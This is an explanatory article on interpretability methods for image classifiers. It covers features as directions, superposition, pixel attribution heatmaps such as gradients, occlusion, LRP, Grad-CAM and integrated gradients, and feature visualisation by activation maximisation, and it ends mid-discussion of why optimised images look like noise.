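# Methods for explaining what a neural network feature responds to in a given image

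## What it means to explain a feature's response to one image

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "iguana" or "school bus". The network computes many layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the scores, and some of these numbers rise when the image contains an edge, a patch of fur or a wheel. A feature is a unit or direction among these numbers whose response can be measured for any image. Since the early 2010s, researchers have built heatmaps that show where in an image a feature responds, synthetic images that show what it responds to, and methods that try to show both. People often need these methods to explain a single picture, such as one the network has misclassified.

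### Layers, channels and tokens

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. Each layer turns one array of numbers into another using weights learned in training. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of small filters, each a grid of weights covering perhaps 3×3 positions. The network places a filter over one part of the incoming array, multiplies each number by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative sum with zero (a ReLU). It repeats this with the same weights at every other position. The results from one filter form a channel, a map with one number for each position on a spatial grid. A layer with 500 filters has 500 channels on the same grid, so each position has a vector of 500 numbers.

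A unit at one position depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. For a 3×3 filter in the first layer, that is nine pixels. A 3×3 filter in the second layer covers nine first-layer positions, which together depend on 5×5 pixels, and the field keeps growing with depth until it spans much or all of the image. Most networks also reduce the number of grid positions in later layers. In one experiment, *Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses a later layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from Google. That layer has a grid of 7×7 positions, so 50,000 photographs gave 2,450,000 activations for each unit. At the end, such a network averages each channel over the grid and multiplies the averages by a last set of weights to produce the logits, the raw class scores, which a final formula converts to probabilities.

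A vision transformer works on a list of vectors instead. It cuts the image into squares, often of 16×16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, the patch token. One further vector, the [CLS] token, starts out the same for every image and gathers information about the whole of it; the class scores usually come from its final value. In each layer an attention step gives every token a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, with larger weights where a "query" vector computed from the receiving token matches a "key" vector computed from the sending one. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a transformer layer as two additions, where h stands for all the token vectors together and the formula omits some rescaling steps:

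h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vectors at any depth are therefore the sum of the original token vectors and everything that earlier layers have added.

Attention makes it harder to tell which part of an image a feature is responding to than in a convolutional network. One attention step can carry information from any patch to any other, so after the first layer a patch token can depend on the whole image. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of models that process images together with text, shows units in later layers whose responses line up poorly with the objects in the image, and suggests this mixing of information across patches as one reason.

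### A feature as a direction

Let f_l(x) be the vector of activations that layer l produces for image x. *Feature Accentuation* defines a feature as a vector v in the same space and its response as a dot product, in which each activation is multiplied by the matching entry of v and the products are summed:

f_v(x) = f_l(x) · v

The number f_v(x) is the feature's activation. If v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, the feature is a single unit. If l is also the last layer, that unit is a class logit. If v has other entries, it is a direction that no single unit represents. Single units are natural candidates for features where the network applies a ReLU to each one separately, but no operation singles them out in the running sum of a transformer's token vectors.

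Barez and colleagues use "feature" more narrowly. For them, a feature belongs to a concept, and its activation must both predict the concept's presence and influence what the model does. Under the broader definition, v may not represent anything, so an explanation has to establish whether it does. The broader definition also assumes that features are straight directions, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

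Suppose a hypothetical layer has a 2×2 grid and two channels. Channel 1 responds to scaly texture and channel 2 to green. The direction v = (0.6, 0.8), applied at each position, responds to both.

| Position | Channel 1 (scales) | Channel 2 (green) | Response along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
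| Total | 4 | 3 | 4.8 |

The response at top left is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Laid over the image, the last column is already a crude heatmap, strongest at top left and next strongest at top right. But it doesn't show what produced each response. Scales account for 1.8 of the 2.6 at top left, while the whole response at top right comes from green. Quite different contents can also produce the same activation. A top-left vector of (1, 2.5), which is mostly green, would also have given 2.6.

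### The iguana: where and what

*Feature Accentuation* illustrates the same gap with a photograph of an iguana that raises several of InceptionV1's class logits. An attribution map for each logit scores regions by their contribution to that logit. If the logit for "terrapin", a kind of turtle, is among those raised and its map marks the head and neck, the map doesn't show whether the skin's texture, its colour or the outline of the head raised the logit. The map for "iguana" may mark the same region.

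The other standard tool is feature visualisation, which uses optimisation to synthesise an image that strongly excites the chosen feature. It gives one picture per logit. If the picture for "terrapin" is full of shells, it shows something about the class, but the iguana in the photograph has no shell, and a viewer cannot tell which part of the photograph resembles the picture. Feature accentuation, the paper's proposal, changes the iguana photograph itself to make whatever excites the logit more pronounced.

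An example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) shows how little location alone explains. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces placed three people in the groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60 or over, and the heatmaps for all three marked the eye region. When the researchers examined the channels involved, they traced the youngest classification to large irises and round eyes, the middle one to more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows, and the oldest to wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs, along with a large nose.

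A heatmap explains a feature's response to one image, so it is called a local explanation. A feature visualisation is called global because it describes the feature across all images. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a semi-local kind for groups of images that share a category or concept. A local explanation of one iguana photograph doesn't establish that the feature responds to the same thing in the next photograph. A global explanation can miss what the feature responds to in an atypical image. *Feature Accentuation* points out that a unit can respond strongly to a wide range of images, while the optimisation used for feature visualisation tends to converge on much the same picture each time. Top-activating examples, the dataset images to which a feature responds most strongly, are real photographs, but any of them may excite the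 feature for a different reason than the image being explained.

### Three questions about one response

We can ask why a feature responded to a particular image, what the feature encodes in general, and how the network used the response in its prediction. Discussions of features often conflate these questions, although each needs its own evidence.

In the invented layer, the feature responded because of scales and some green at top left, and because of green alone at top right. We know what it encodes in general only because the example stipulates it; for a trained network, we would have to infer it from many images. How the network uses the response depends on the later weights. If the network computes a class logit from the channel totals, 4 and 3, with weights 0.8 and −0.6, the logit is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4. Removing the feature's entire contribution, 4.8 times v, reduces the totals to 1.12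 and −0.84, but the logit is still 1.4 because the weights are perpendicular to v. This logit therefore does not depend on the feature, even though the feature responds strongly and for an identifiable reason.

Achtibat and colleagues report a similar mismatch in real networks, where the images that activate a channel most strongly are not always those in which the channel contributes most to the output. They therefore choose example images by the channel's estimated contribution to a prediction instead of by its activation.

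Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate the possible claims further, into six levels. The weakest is that the activations contain some information about the feature. Stronger claims are that a decoder of a stated kind can recover the feature's value accurately, and that the data suffice to identify its direction. The other three concern the network's behaviour: that it is preserved when a reconstruction replaces the original activations, that it changes through the claimed pathway when someone alters the feature, and that the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. The levels are not strictly ordered. A researcher can identify a direction correctly and still not know whether later layers use it. Heatmaps and synthetic images can suggest whether they do, but confirming it requires intervening on the feature and measuring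 what changes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation may address the right question and still be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other, because the person already knows what an iguana looks like. A heatmap centred on the animal's head seems correct because a human would use the head too, and *Feature Accentuation* warns against this confirmation bias. If the network in fact relied on the foliage behind the animal, a map that marked the foliage would be faithful but would look like a malfunction of the method.

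The risk is greatest for methods that explain a network after it has been trained. As Wan and colleagues note, such methods derive the explanation separately from the prediction, so the two need not agree. Their comparison of twelve heatmap methods on photographs of birds gives a small example. They measured how easy a map is to take in by the share of pixels it highlights, and its fidelity by how far the network's confidence drops when they blank the pixels that the map ranks highest. KPCA-CAM highlighted 13% of the pixels, compared with 23% for the widely used Grad-CAM, but blanking its top pixels lowered confidence by only 0.127, compared with 0.177 for Grad-CAM. A small highlighted area is only a rough measure of what people find convincing, but the comparison shows that a map can highlight fewer pixels and also be less faithful to the network.

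### Superposition and units that respond to unrelated things

Even a perfectly faithful method faces a difficulty with polysemantic units, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* describes a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although cats and cars share no known property that would explain this. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several studies that found polysemantic units in vision models, including the Circuits thread, a series of articles that includes *Zoom In* (2020). A synthetic image of a cat doesn't help explain why the cat-and-car unit responded to a photograph of a car. A local explanation of its response to that photograph can be entirely correct without showing that the unit also responds to cats.

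The leading account of polysemantic units is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates it in small networks trained on synthetic data. When features are sparse, meaning that each is present in few inputs, a network can give them overlapping directions and so fit more of them in. The cost is interference: a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up others. For a direction v of length one, and leaving aside noise,

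f_v(x) = s_v + Σ_j (v · w_j) s_j

where s_v is the strength of v's own feature in the image, and w_j and s_j are the direction and strength of every other feature. Shi and colleagues illustrate the geometry with five features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of about 0.31. If the image contains only one feature, at strength 10, its neighbour has an activation of 3.1 despite being absent. Anyone who explains the 3.1 by looking for the neighbour's content in the image is looking for something that is not there. Later layers may also discard such a response, since a ReLU with a suitable threshold can suppress weak interference.

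Polysemantic units alone do not prove superposition. If the invented layer represented "cat" along (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (0.8, −0.6), channel 1 would rise for both cats and cars. There would still be no superposition, because the layer would have as many channels as features, and the two directions are at right angles and do not interfere. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a rotation of 45 degrees. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* treats units that respond to several visual concepts as strong evidence of superposition, so this point weakens its conclusion. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough units for every feature.

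The cause affects what an explainer should do. If the network has only rotated its features, measuring along the right directions separates cats from cars completely. Under superposition, the network has more feature directions than dimensions, and some interference remains even along the correct ones. The main attempt to find these directions uses sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set.

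A coherent set of top-activating examples also doesn't show that the network represents a direction. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns among a language model's top examples for random directions about as often as for the model's own units. The rate for images may differ, but a shared theme among a feature's strongest images is weak evidence unless random directions in the same layer produce such themes less often.

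## Heatmaps of where a feature responds, from 2013

A heatmap explains a single number f(x) that the network computes from the image x. This number is the logit for a class or the activation f_v(x) for an internal feature. A convolutional feature has an activation at every grid position, so the user first has to choose between the response at one position, the largest response and the sum over all positions. If a photograph contains two iguanas, a map for the sum can mark both animals, while a map for the largest response marks the one that activated the feature more strongly. Researchers devised most heatmap methods for class logits, but the formulas also work for any activation.

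### The feature's own activation map

The simplest heatmap is the grid of responses along v, enlarged to the size of the image. With a 224×224-pixel image and a 7×7 grid, each cell covers 32×32 pixels. Interpolation fills the pixels in between with weighted averages of the nearest cells, so the map looks smooth even though it is computed from only 49 numbers.

Such a map shows where on the grid the feature is active, but not which pixels activated the feature, because a unit late in the network has a receptive field much larger than the 32×32 pixels beneath it. A class logit has no activation map because the network averages over the grid before computing the logit. Solving both problems requires a way to trace a response back towards the pixels.

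### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from an easy case. If f(x) were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to the given image x₀ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of f:

w = ∂f/∂x at x = x₀

M_ij = max_c |w_ijc|

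Here M_ij is the heatmap's value for the pixel in row i and column j, and c runs over the three colour channels. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives during training by working backwards from the output, gives all the weights in one pass. To explain an internal feature, one starts the backward pass at that feature instead of at the logit. Pixels outside the feature's receptive field score exactly zero.

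The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to place boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their network had learned only from image labels, and it got 46.4% of the images wrong when allowed five guesses per image. The winner, which had trained on object locations, got 29.9% wrong. Simonyan and colleagues had to use colour to extend the marked area, because the gradient may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

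A gradient measures how f would change if a pixel changed slightly. That can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed. Take a feature with one input,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although f would be 0 without the input. The feature has saturated, and a gradient map leaves blank the very evidence that saturated it.

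Gradient maps also tend to look grainy, because the derivatives vary sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over N copies of the image with random noise ε_n:

M = (1/N) Σ_n ∂f/∂x at x₀ + ε_n

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses 50 noisy copies, with a noise standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range. Averaging makes the map steadier but does little about saturation. In the example, adding a small amount of noise to x = 2 almost never moves it into the region below 1 where the gradient is nonzero.

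### Occlusion

One can also cover part of the image and measure what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the network's response at every position p:

M(p) = f(x) − f(x with the square at p)

They recorded both the probability of the correct class and the total activation of one channel in the fifth layer, the channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. Their three photographs show that a feature's map and a class's map can differ. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered both the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a picture with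 several objects, the strongest channel responded to human faces, while the class probability depended on the dog.

Occlusion needs no derivatives, and it measures an actual change in the response. It also works on the saturated feature above, since changing x from 2 to 0 lowers f by 1. However, it needs a separate run of the network for every position of the square. The square's own edges and colour may also excite or suppress the feature. If either of two regions is enough to excite the feature fully, covering one at a time doesn't change the response, so neither appears on the map.

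### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus's main tool was the deconvnet, which runs the network's operations in reverse. It keeps the activation to be explained, sets all others in that layer to zero and works down to the pixels. At each layer it first undoes max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, by returning values to where the maxima were. It then removes negative values and applies the layer's filters, flipped. The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph. For one fifth-layer channel, the nine image patches that excited it most seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background.

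Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the gradient and found that the two differ only at ReLUs. Let z be the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass and g the signal that reaches it in the backward pass. The gradient passes g on where z was positive, while the deconvnet passes g on where g is positive, whatever z was. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It passes g on only where both z and g are positive, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The table applies the rules to four invented units.

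| z (upward) | g (downward) | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without max-pooling, so it had none of the recorded positions that the deconvnet relies on. Guided backpropagation works on any layer of such a network, and to explain an internal feature, one again starts at that feature. Because the method discards every negative signal, it leaves out everything that held the response down, and the resulting pixel values are no longer the derivative of f. The maps look sharp and follow the outlines of objects, but this does not show that they depend on what the network has learned. Randomisation tests from 2018 onwards check whether they do.

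### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the response as a quantity to divide up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, assign each unit a relevance R and require the relevances in every layer to add up to f(x). Their basic rule passes the relevance of unit j down to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

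R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

where z_ij is the activation of input i times its weight, and z_j is the sum of these products plus the unit's bias, a constant learned in training. An input that feeds several units adds up the relevance it receives from all of them. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1, they receive 2 and 1. If later layers had given the same unit a relevance of 6, they would receive 4 and 2.

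Trouble starts when contributions cancel. With contributions of 2 and −1.9, z_j is only 0.1, and a relevance of 3 turns into 60 and −57. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small constant to z_j, moving it away from zero. With ε = 0.9 the inputs receive 6 and −5.7, so only 0.3 of the original 3 reaches them and the constant absorbs the rest. The αβ-rule normalises positive and negative contributions separately. In a common notation with α − β = 1,

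R_i←j = (α z⁺_ij / z⁺_j − β z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) R_j

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts. With α = 2 and β = 1 the inputs receive 6 and −3, which again sum to 3. With α = 1 and β = 0 they receive 3 and 0, and the map no longer shows evidence against the response.

Requiring relevance to be conserved doesn't determine a single correct map. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against a class. The explanation therefore depends partly on which rule is chosen. The basic rule is also closely related to the gradient methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that on ReLU networks without biases, the ε-rule amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient. The ε-rule therefore also fails on the saturated feature. At x = 2, the ReLU outputs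 0, the constant 1 accounts for the whole response, and the bias absorbs all the relevance.

To explain an internal feature, LRP starts with the feature's activation and sets the relevance of everything else in that layer to zero. If the feature is a direction v, each unit k starts with its share of the dot product, a_k v_k. In the invented two-channel layer from before, the response of 2.6 at top left is split into 1.8 for the scales channel and 0.8 for the green channel, and the rules propagate each share back to the pixels. Later methods that condition relevance on a feature build on this step.

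### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation maps (CAM), from 2016, stop at the last convolutional layer instead of going down to the pixels. They exploit the way many networks end, with an average over the grid followed by one weight per channel. Because averaging and weighting are both linear, one can apply the weights at each position first. With A_k,ij for the activation of channel k at position (i, j) and w_k for its weight in the class logit, the map is

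M_ij = Σ_k w_k A_k,ij

In the invented layer, the logit weighted the channel totals by 0.8 for scales and −0.6 for green. Its heatmap is therefore 1.8 at top left, −1.2 at top right, 0.8 at bottom left and 0 at bottom right. These values add up to the logit, 1.4. The feature along v had a response of 1.6 at top right, where there was only green. The two heatmaps are both correct but differ there because green raised the feature and lowered the logit.

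Grad-CAM, from 2017, replaces the weights with averaged gradients and so works for any network with a convolutional layer:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f/∂A_k,ij

M_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k,ij)

Z is the number of grid positions, and the ReLU removes regions that contribute negatively to f, such as the top right in the example. To explain an internal feature, f is set to the feature's activation and A to the activations of an earlier convolutional layer. If the feature is in layer A and f is the sum of its activations over all positions, the averaged gradients are the entries of v, and Grad-CAM returns the feature's activation map with negative values set to zero.

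Averaging the gradient over the grid treats a channel as equally important at every position. That is correct if the network averages the grid next, but many face-recognition networks instead give each position its own weights in the next layer. For such networks, one can multiply each activation by the gradient at its own position, as HiResCAM (2020) does.

### What one cell of the grid depends on

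Like the plain activation map, CAM and Grad-CAM produce a coarse grid that the user enlarges to the size of the image. The enlargement presumes that a cell depends on the pixels directly beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this by changing the image until a chosen cell k of a 7×7 grid fell silent. They added up the absolute activations of all channels at that cell, took the gradient g of this sum with respect to the pixels, and repeated the step

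x̄ ← x̄ − η g / max|g|

The method repeats the gradient step 500 times with η = 1/255, starting from the original photograph. Each step is divided by the largest gradient, so the most sensitive pixel changes by one brightness level. The total change at each pixel, |x̄ − x|, is then slightly blurred to form the map of what the cell depends on.

When the classifier ResNet101 processed a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a compact part, such as the head or an ear, and others on areas that stretched across the body and into the background. In the shallowest face-recognition network, each cell mostly drew on the part of the face beneath it. In two deeper networks, the cells in the top row drew on the middle of the face, although an enlarged activation map would have placed their response on the forehead or above it.

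Zhang and Günther show this with pictures of a few images and give no figure for how far the dependence spreads, so their results do not establish how often an enlarged map misleads or by how much. The pixels that silence a cell most efficiently also need not be the ones that excited it, since the procedure can add something that suppresses the response. Even so, if changing distant pixels changes the cell, then the cell doesn't depend only on the pixels beneath it. Someone explaining a feature deep in a network should therefore read the enlarged map as showing the unit's position, and start a gradient, occlusion or relevance calculation from that unit to find the pixels it responds to.

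The same procedure, run on a class logit, gives a pixel-level heatmap. On photographs of 1,000 classes, removing the top-ranked 10% of pixels harmed classification more with FAME's ranking than with Grad-CAM's (0.43 against 0.27 on the researchers' scale), but at 50% Grad-CAM was slightly ahead. FAME is also slower, taking 2,116 seconds to explain 700 pairs of faces, compared with 366 for Grad-CAM.

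### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by looking at more than one image. It starts from a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of evidence, and moves in a straight line to the given image x, adding up the gradients on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

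In the saturated example, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points 2t. The gradient is 1 until t reaches ½ and 0 after that, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, whereas the plain gradient gave 0. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a few dozen points on the path. For an internal feature, f is again f_v.

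The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the map explains the difference in the feature's response between two images. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the attribution in the example is 0, because the feature responds equally strongly at 1.5 and at 2. Both attributions are correct, since each is relative to its own baseline.

Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: all zeros, the average of the dataset, one or more training images, and a blurred copy of the given image. An all-zero baseline is often black, and since the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, a black pixel scores 0 however much the feature depends on it. If a feature responds to the dark spots on an animal, a black baseline can leave the spots unmarked. A blurred copy keeps the broad colours, so it suits a feature that responds to fine texture but is nearly useless for one that responds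 to green. Averaging the scores over many training images used as baselines avoids singling out one colour, but requires a separate path for each image. Before trusting any of these baselines for an internal feature, one should compute f_v(x′). If the baseline activates the feature, the scores account only for the difference between f_v(x) and f_v(x′).

Occlusion has the same problem, because the grey of the square is also a baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, and that a heatmap means little unless its user reports them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the methods, but some must come from the methods measuring different things.

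### Random and learned masks

RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, hides many regions at once and at random. It draws N masks M_n, each a small random grid of zeros and ones enlarged to a soft pattern, multiplies the image by each mask and records the response. The score of pixel p is in effect the average response over the masks that left p visible:

S(p) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ_n f(x ⊙ M_n) M_n(p)

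E[M] is the average value of a mask, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The method needs only the value of f, so it works for any activation we can read out.

Random masks can find evidence that single occlusions miss. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 if either of two patches, A and B, is visible, and 0 otherwise. A third patch, C, is irrelevant. Covering any one patch changes nothing, so occlusion gives all three a score of 0. If random masks show each patch half the time, the average response is 1 when A is visible, 1 when B is visible and 0.75 when C is visible. A and B score only 0.25 higher than C, and measuring such a gap reliably takes many masks. In Zhang and Günther's timings, a variant for faces that used 500 masks per pair took 7,426 seconds for the 700 pairs, about twenty times as long as Grad-CAM.

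Fong and Vedaldi (2017) search for one good mask instead of averaging over many. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a baseline such as a blurred copy. Gradient descent looks for the mask that minimises

f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x′) + λ Σ_i (1 − m_i)

The first term favours masks that remove the response, and the second penalises each hidden pixel by λ, so the result approximates the smallest region whose removal suppresses f. In the example with A and B, the mask has to hide both patches, and it leaves C visible. The search can also find a scatter of pixels that disrupts the network without covering any evidence, so Fong and Vedaldi add terms that penalise ragged masks. Even with these terms, blurring may not remove the evidence, because modern networks cope well with heavily blurred images, as Zhang and Günther point out.

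### Attribution in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the attention weights offer a tempting shortcut. The weights with which the [CLS] token gathers information from the patches form a row of numbers, one per patch, and laid out on the patch grid they look like a heatmap. An attention weight is only one factor in a contribution, though. Patch i sends a "value" vector u_i, which the network computes from its token, and the receiving token t adds up these vectors with the attention weights A_ti. The contribution of patch i to a feature along v is therefore

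A_ti (v · u_i)

Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.5 along v, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 6. Their contributions are 0.4 and 1.2, so the second patch contributes three times as much with a quarter of the weight. The weights also don't depend on what one wants to explain, so "iguana", "terrapin" and every internal feature would get the same attention map. And because attention mixes information across patches, a large weight on a patch's token may reflect pixels from other patches. Attention rollout (2020) accounts for this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, but it still leaves out the values and the target being explained.

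Chefer and colleagues published two methods in 2021 that bring the target back in. Their Generic Attention Explainability multiplies each weight by its gradient, drops negative results and averages over the heads, the parallel sets of attention weights within a layer:

Ā = mean over heads of ReLU(∂f/∂A ⊙ A)

R ← R + Ā R

R starts as the identity matrix, in which each token is relevant only to itself, and the update repeats from the first layer to the last. The row of R for the token at which f is measured then gives the relevance scores. The gradient adds information missing from the raw weight, namely how much f changes with that weight. In the example, ∂f/∂A_ti is v · u_i, so the products of weight and gradient are again 0.4 and 1.2. Their other method, from Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization, uses LRP relevances in place of the weights A.

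*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes two obstacles to applying full LRP to a transformer. Layer normalisation rescales each token by the mean and spread of its own entries, so every output depends on every input in a way that the proportional rule cannot divide. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. If a weight of 0.2 and a value of 6 produce a contribution of 1.2, it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the weight. Conservative propagation (2022) treats the weights and the normalisation statistics as constants and sends all relevance through the values. DAVE (2026) does the same, and averages over transformed copies of the image to remove the grid pattern caused by cutting the image into squares. AttnLRP (2024) sends relevance through both the values and the weights, and from the weights back to the queries and keys that produced them.

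If the attention weights are treated as constants, the map shows which content reached the feature, given where attention went, but omits whatever in the image directed attention there. For example, if a leaf beside the iguana caused a token to attend to the eye, the leaf receives no credit for that.

*Playing the Network Backward* keeps the weights fixed and adds a setting, τ, that sharpens the αβ-rule. Each unit divides relevance in proportion to the contributions raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 1, contributions of 2 and 1 split a relevance of 3 into 2 and 1, as before; with τ = 0.5, they split it into 2.4 and 0.6. The paper compares methods on the transformer ViT-B/16 using 565 photographs. Localisation measures how much of the attribution falls inside the object's outline. Pixel flipping measures how much of the class score remains after the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so lower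 is better. The paper tunes each method's settings for localisation, on separate images.

| Method | Localisation | Pixel flipping (first 20%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.533 | 7.62 | 0.03 |
| Beyond Attention Visualization | 0.615 | 7.60 | 0.15 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
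| Sharpened αβ-rule | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

The sharpened rule puts the most attribution on the object, while AttnLRP finds the pixels that matter most to the score. Much of the sharpened rule's lead in localisation comes from the sharpening, since its localisation score falls from 0.723 at τ = 0.3 to 0.461 at τ = 1. But a network may use the background, and according to the paper, sharper maps can remove evidence that the network relied on outside the object. AttnLRP's result is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to know why the network responded. These scores are all for class logits, and the ranking could differ for features inside the network.

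### The property that mattered

Wan and colleagues distinguish explanations that show where the evidence is from explanations that give its meaning, and all these methods are of the first kind. Even a more accurate heatmap wouldn't show what the feature responds to in the iguana's head and neck. Integrated gradients can divide the whole response among the pixels, but the total would be the same whether colour or texture produced it.

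A heatmap also does not show what the network learned the property from. In Bacha and George's example, a zebra's stripes light up on the map, but the network could have learned stripes from zebras or from something else in its training images.

Simonyan and colleagues' map keeps only the largest of the three colour derivatives at each pixel. Keeping all three would recover some of the missing information, such as whether the feature is more sensitive to red or to green at that pixel. Texture and outline are harder to recover because they consist of relations between many pixels, and a heatmap has only one score for each pixel.

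## Images synthesised to excite a feature, 2009 to 2017

Activation maximisation, the method behind feature visualisation, holds the network's weights fixed and changes an image's pixels until a chosen feature responds strongly. Unlike a heatmap, the resulting image can show texture and outline.

### Climbing the gradient from noise

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method as an optimisation problem:

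x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without a limit on length, higher contrast alone would raise the response of many features. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give each pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels by backpropagation.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
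4. Rescale the image to the average length of the training images.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

A gradient heatmap uses the same derivatives but computes them once and displays them. For an invented feature of a two-pixel image, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, with the image's norm fixed at ρ = 1, the search can start from x = (1, 0), where f is 3. Adding half the gradient gives (2.5, 2), and rescaling to norm 1 gives (0.78, 0.62), where f is 4.84. The next step raises f to 4.99, close to the maximum of 5 at (0.6, 0.8). The optimal image is proportional to the weights, so for a first-layer unit the method recovers the filter.

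Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on 28×28 handwritten digits and 12×12 patches of natural images. For a given third-layer unit, running the optimisation from nine random starting points mostly produced roughly the same pattern, and that pattern tended not to excite other units. But on 20×20 patches, the optimisation no longer converged on a single pattern.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of photographs in 2013. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty and maximised

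S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S_c is the logit for class c. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end, since the network had learned from photographs with that average subtracted. They chose the logit because one can raise a class's probability by lowering the other logits. With two classes whose logits are both 2, the probability of each is 0.5. Lowering one logit to −2 raises the other class's probability to 0.98 without adding any evidence for it.

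### Why the unconstrained image is noise

On a large network, the bare procedure produces fine-grained patterns that look like static, partly because images have so many pixels. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. If a feature were a weighted sum of them, with weights of average size 0.1, changing each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight would raise the activation by about 150, but hardly anyone would notice the change in the image.

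The network's structure makes some of these patterns especially easy to find. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point to pooling and to strided convolutions, in which a filter skips positions as it moves. Both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and each optimisation step adds that pattern to the image. They don't claim to explain the noise fully, but they connect it to adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies because of a tiny perturbation.

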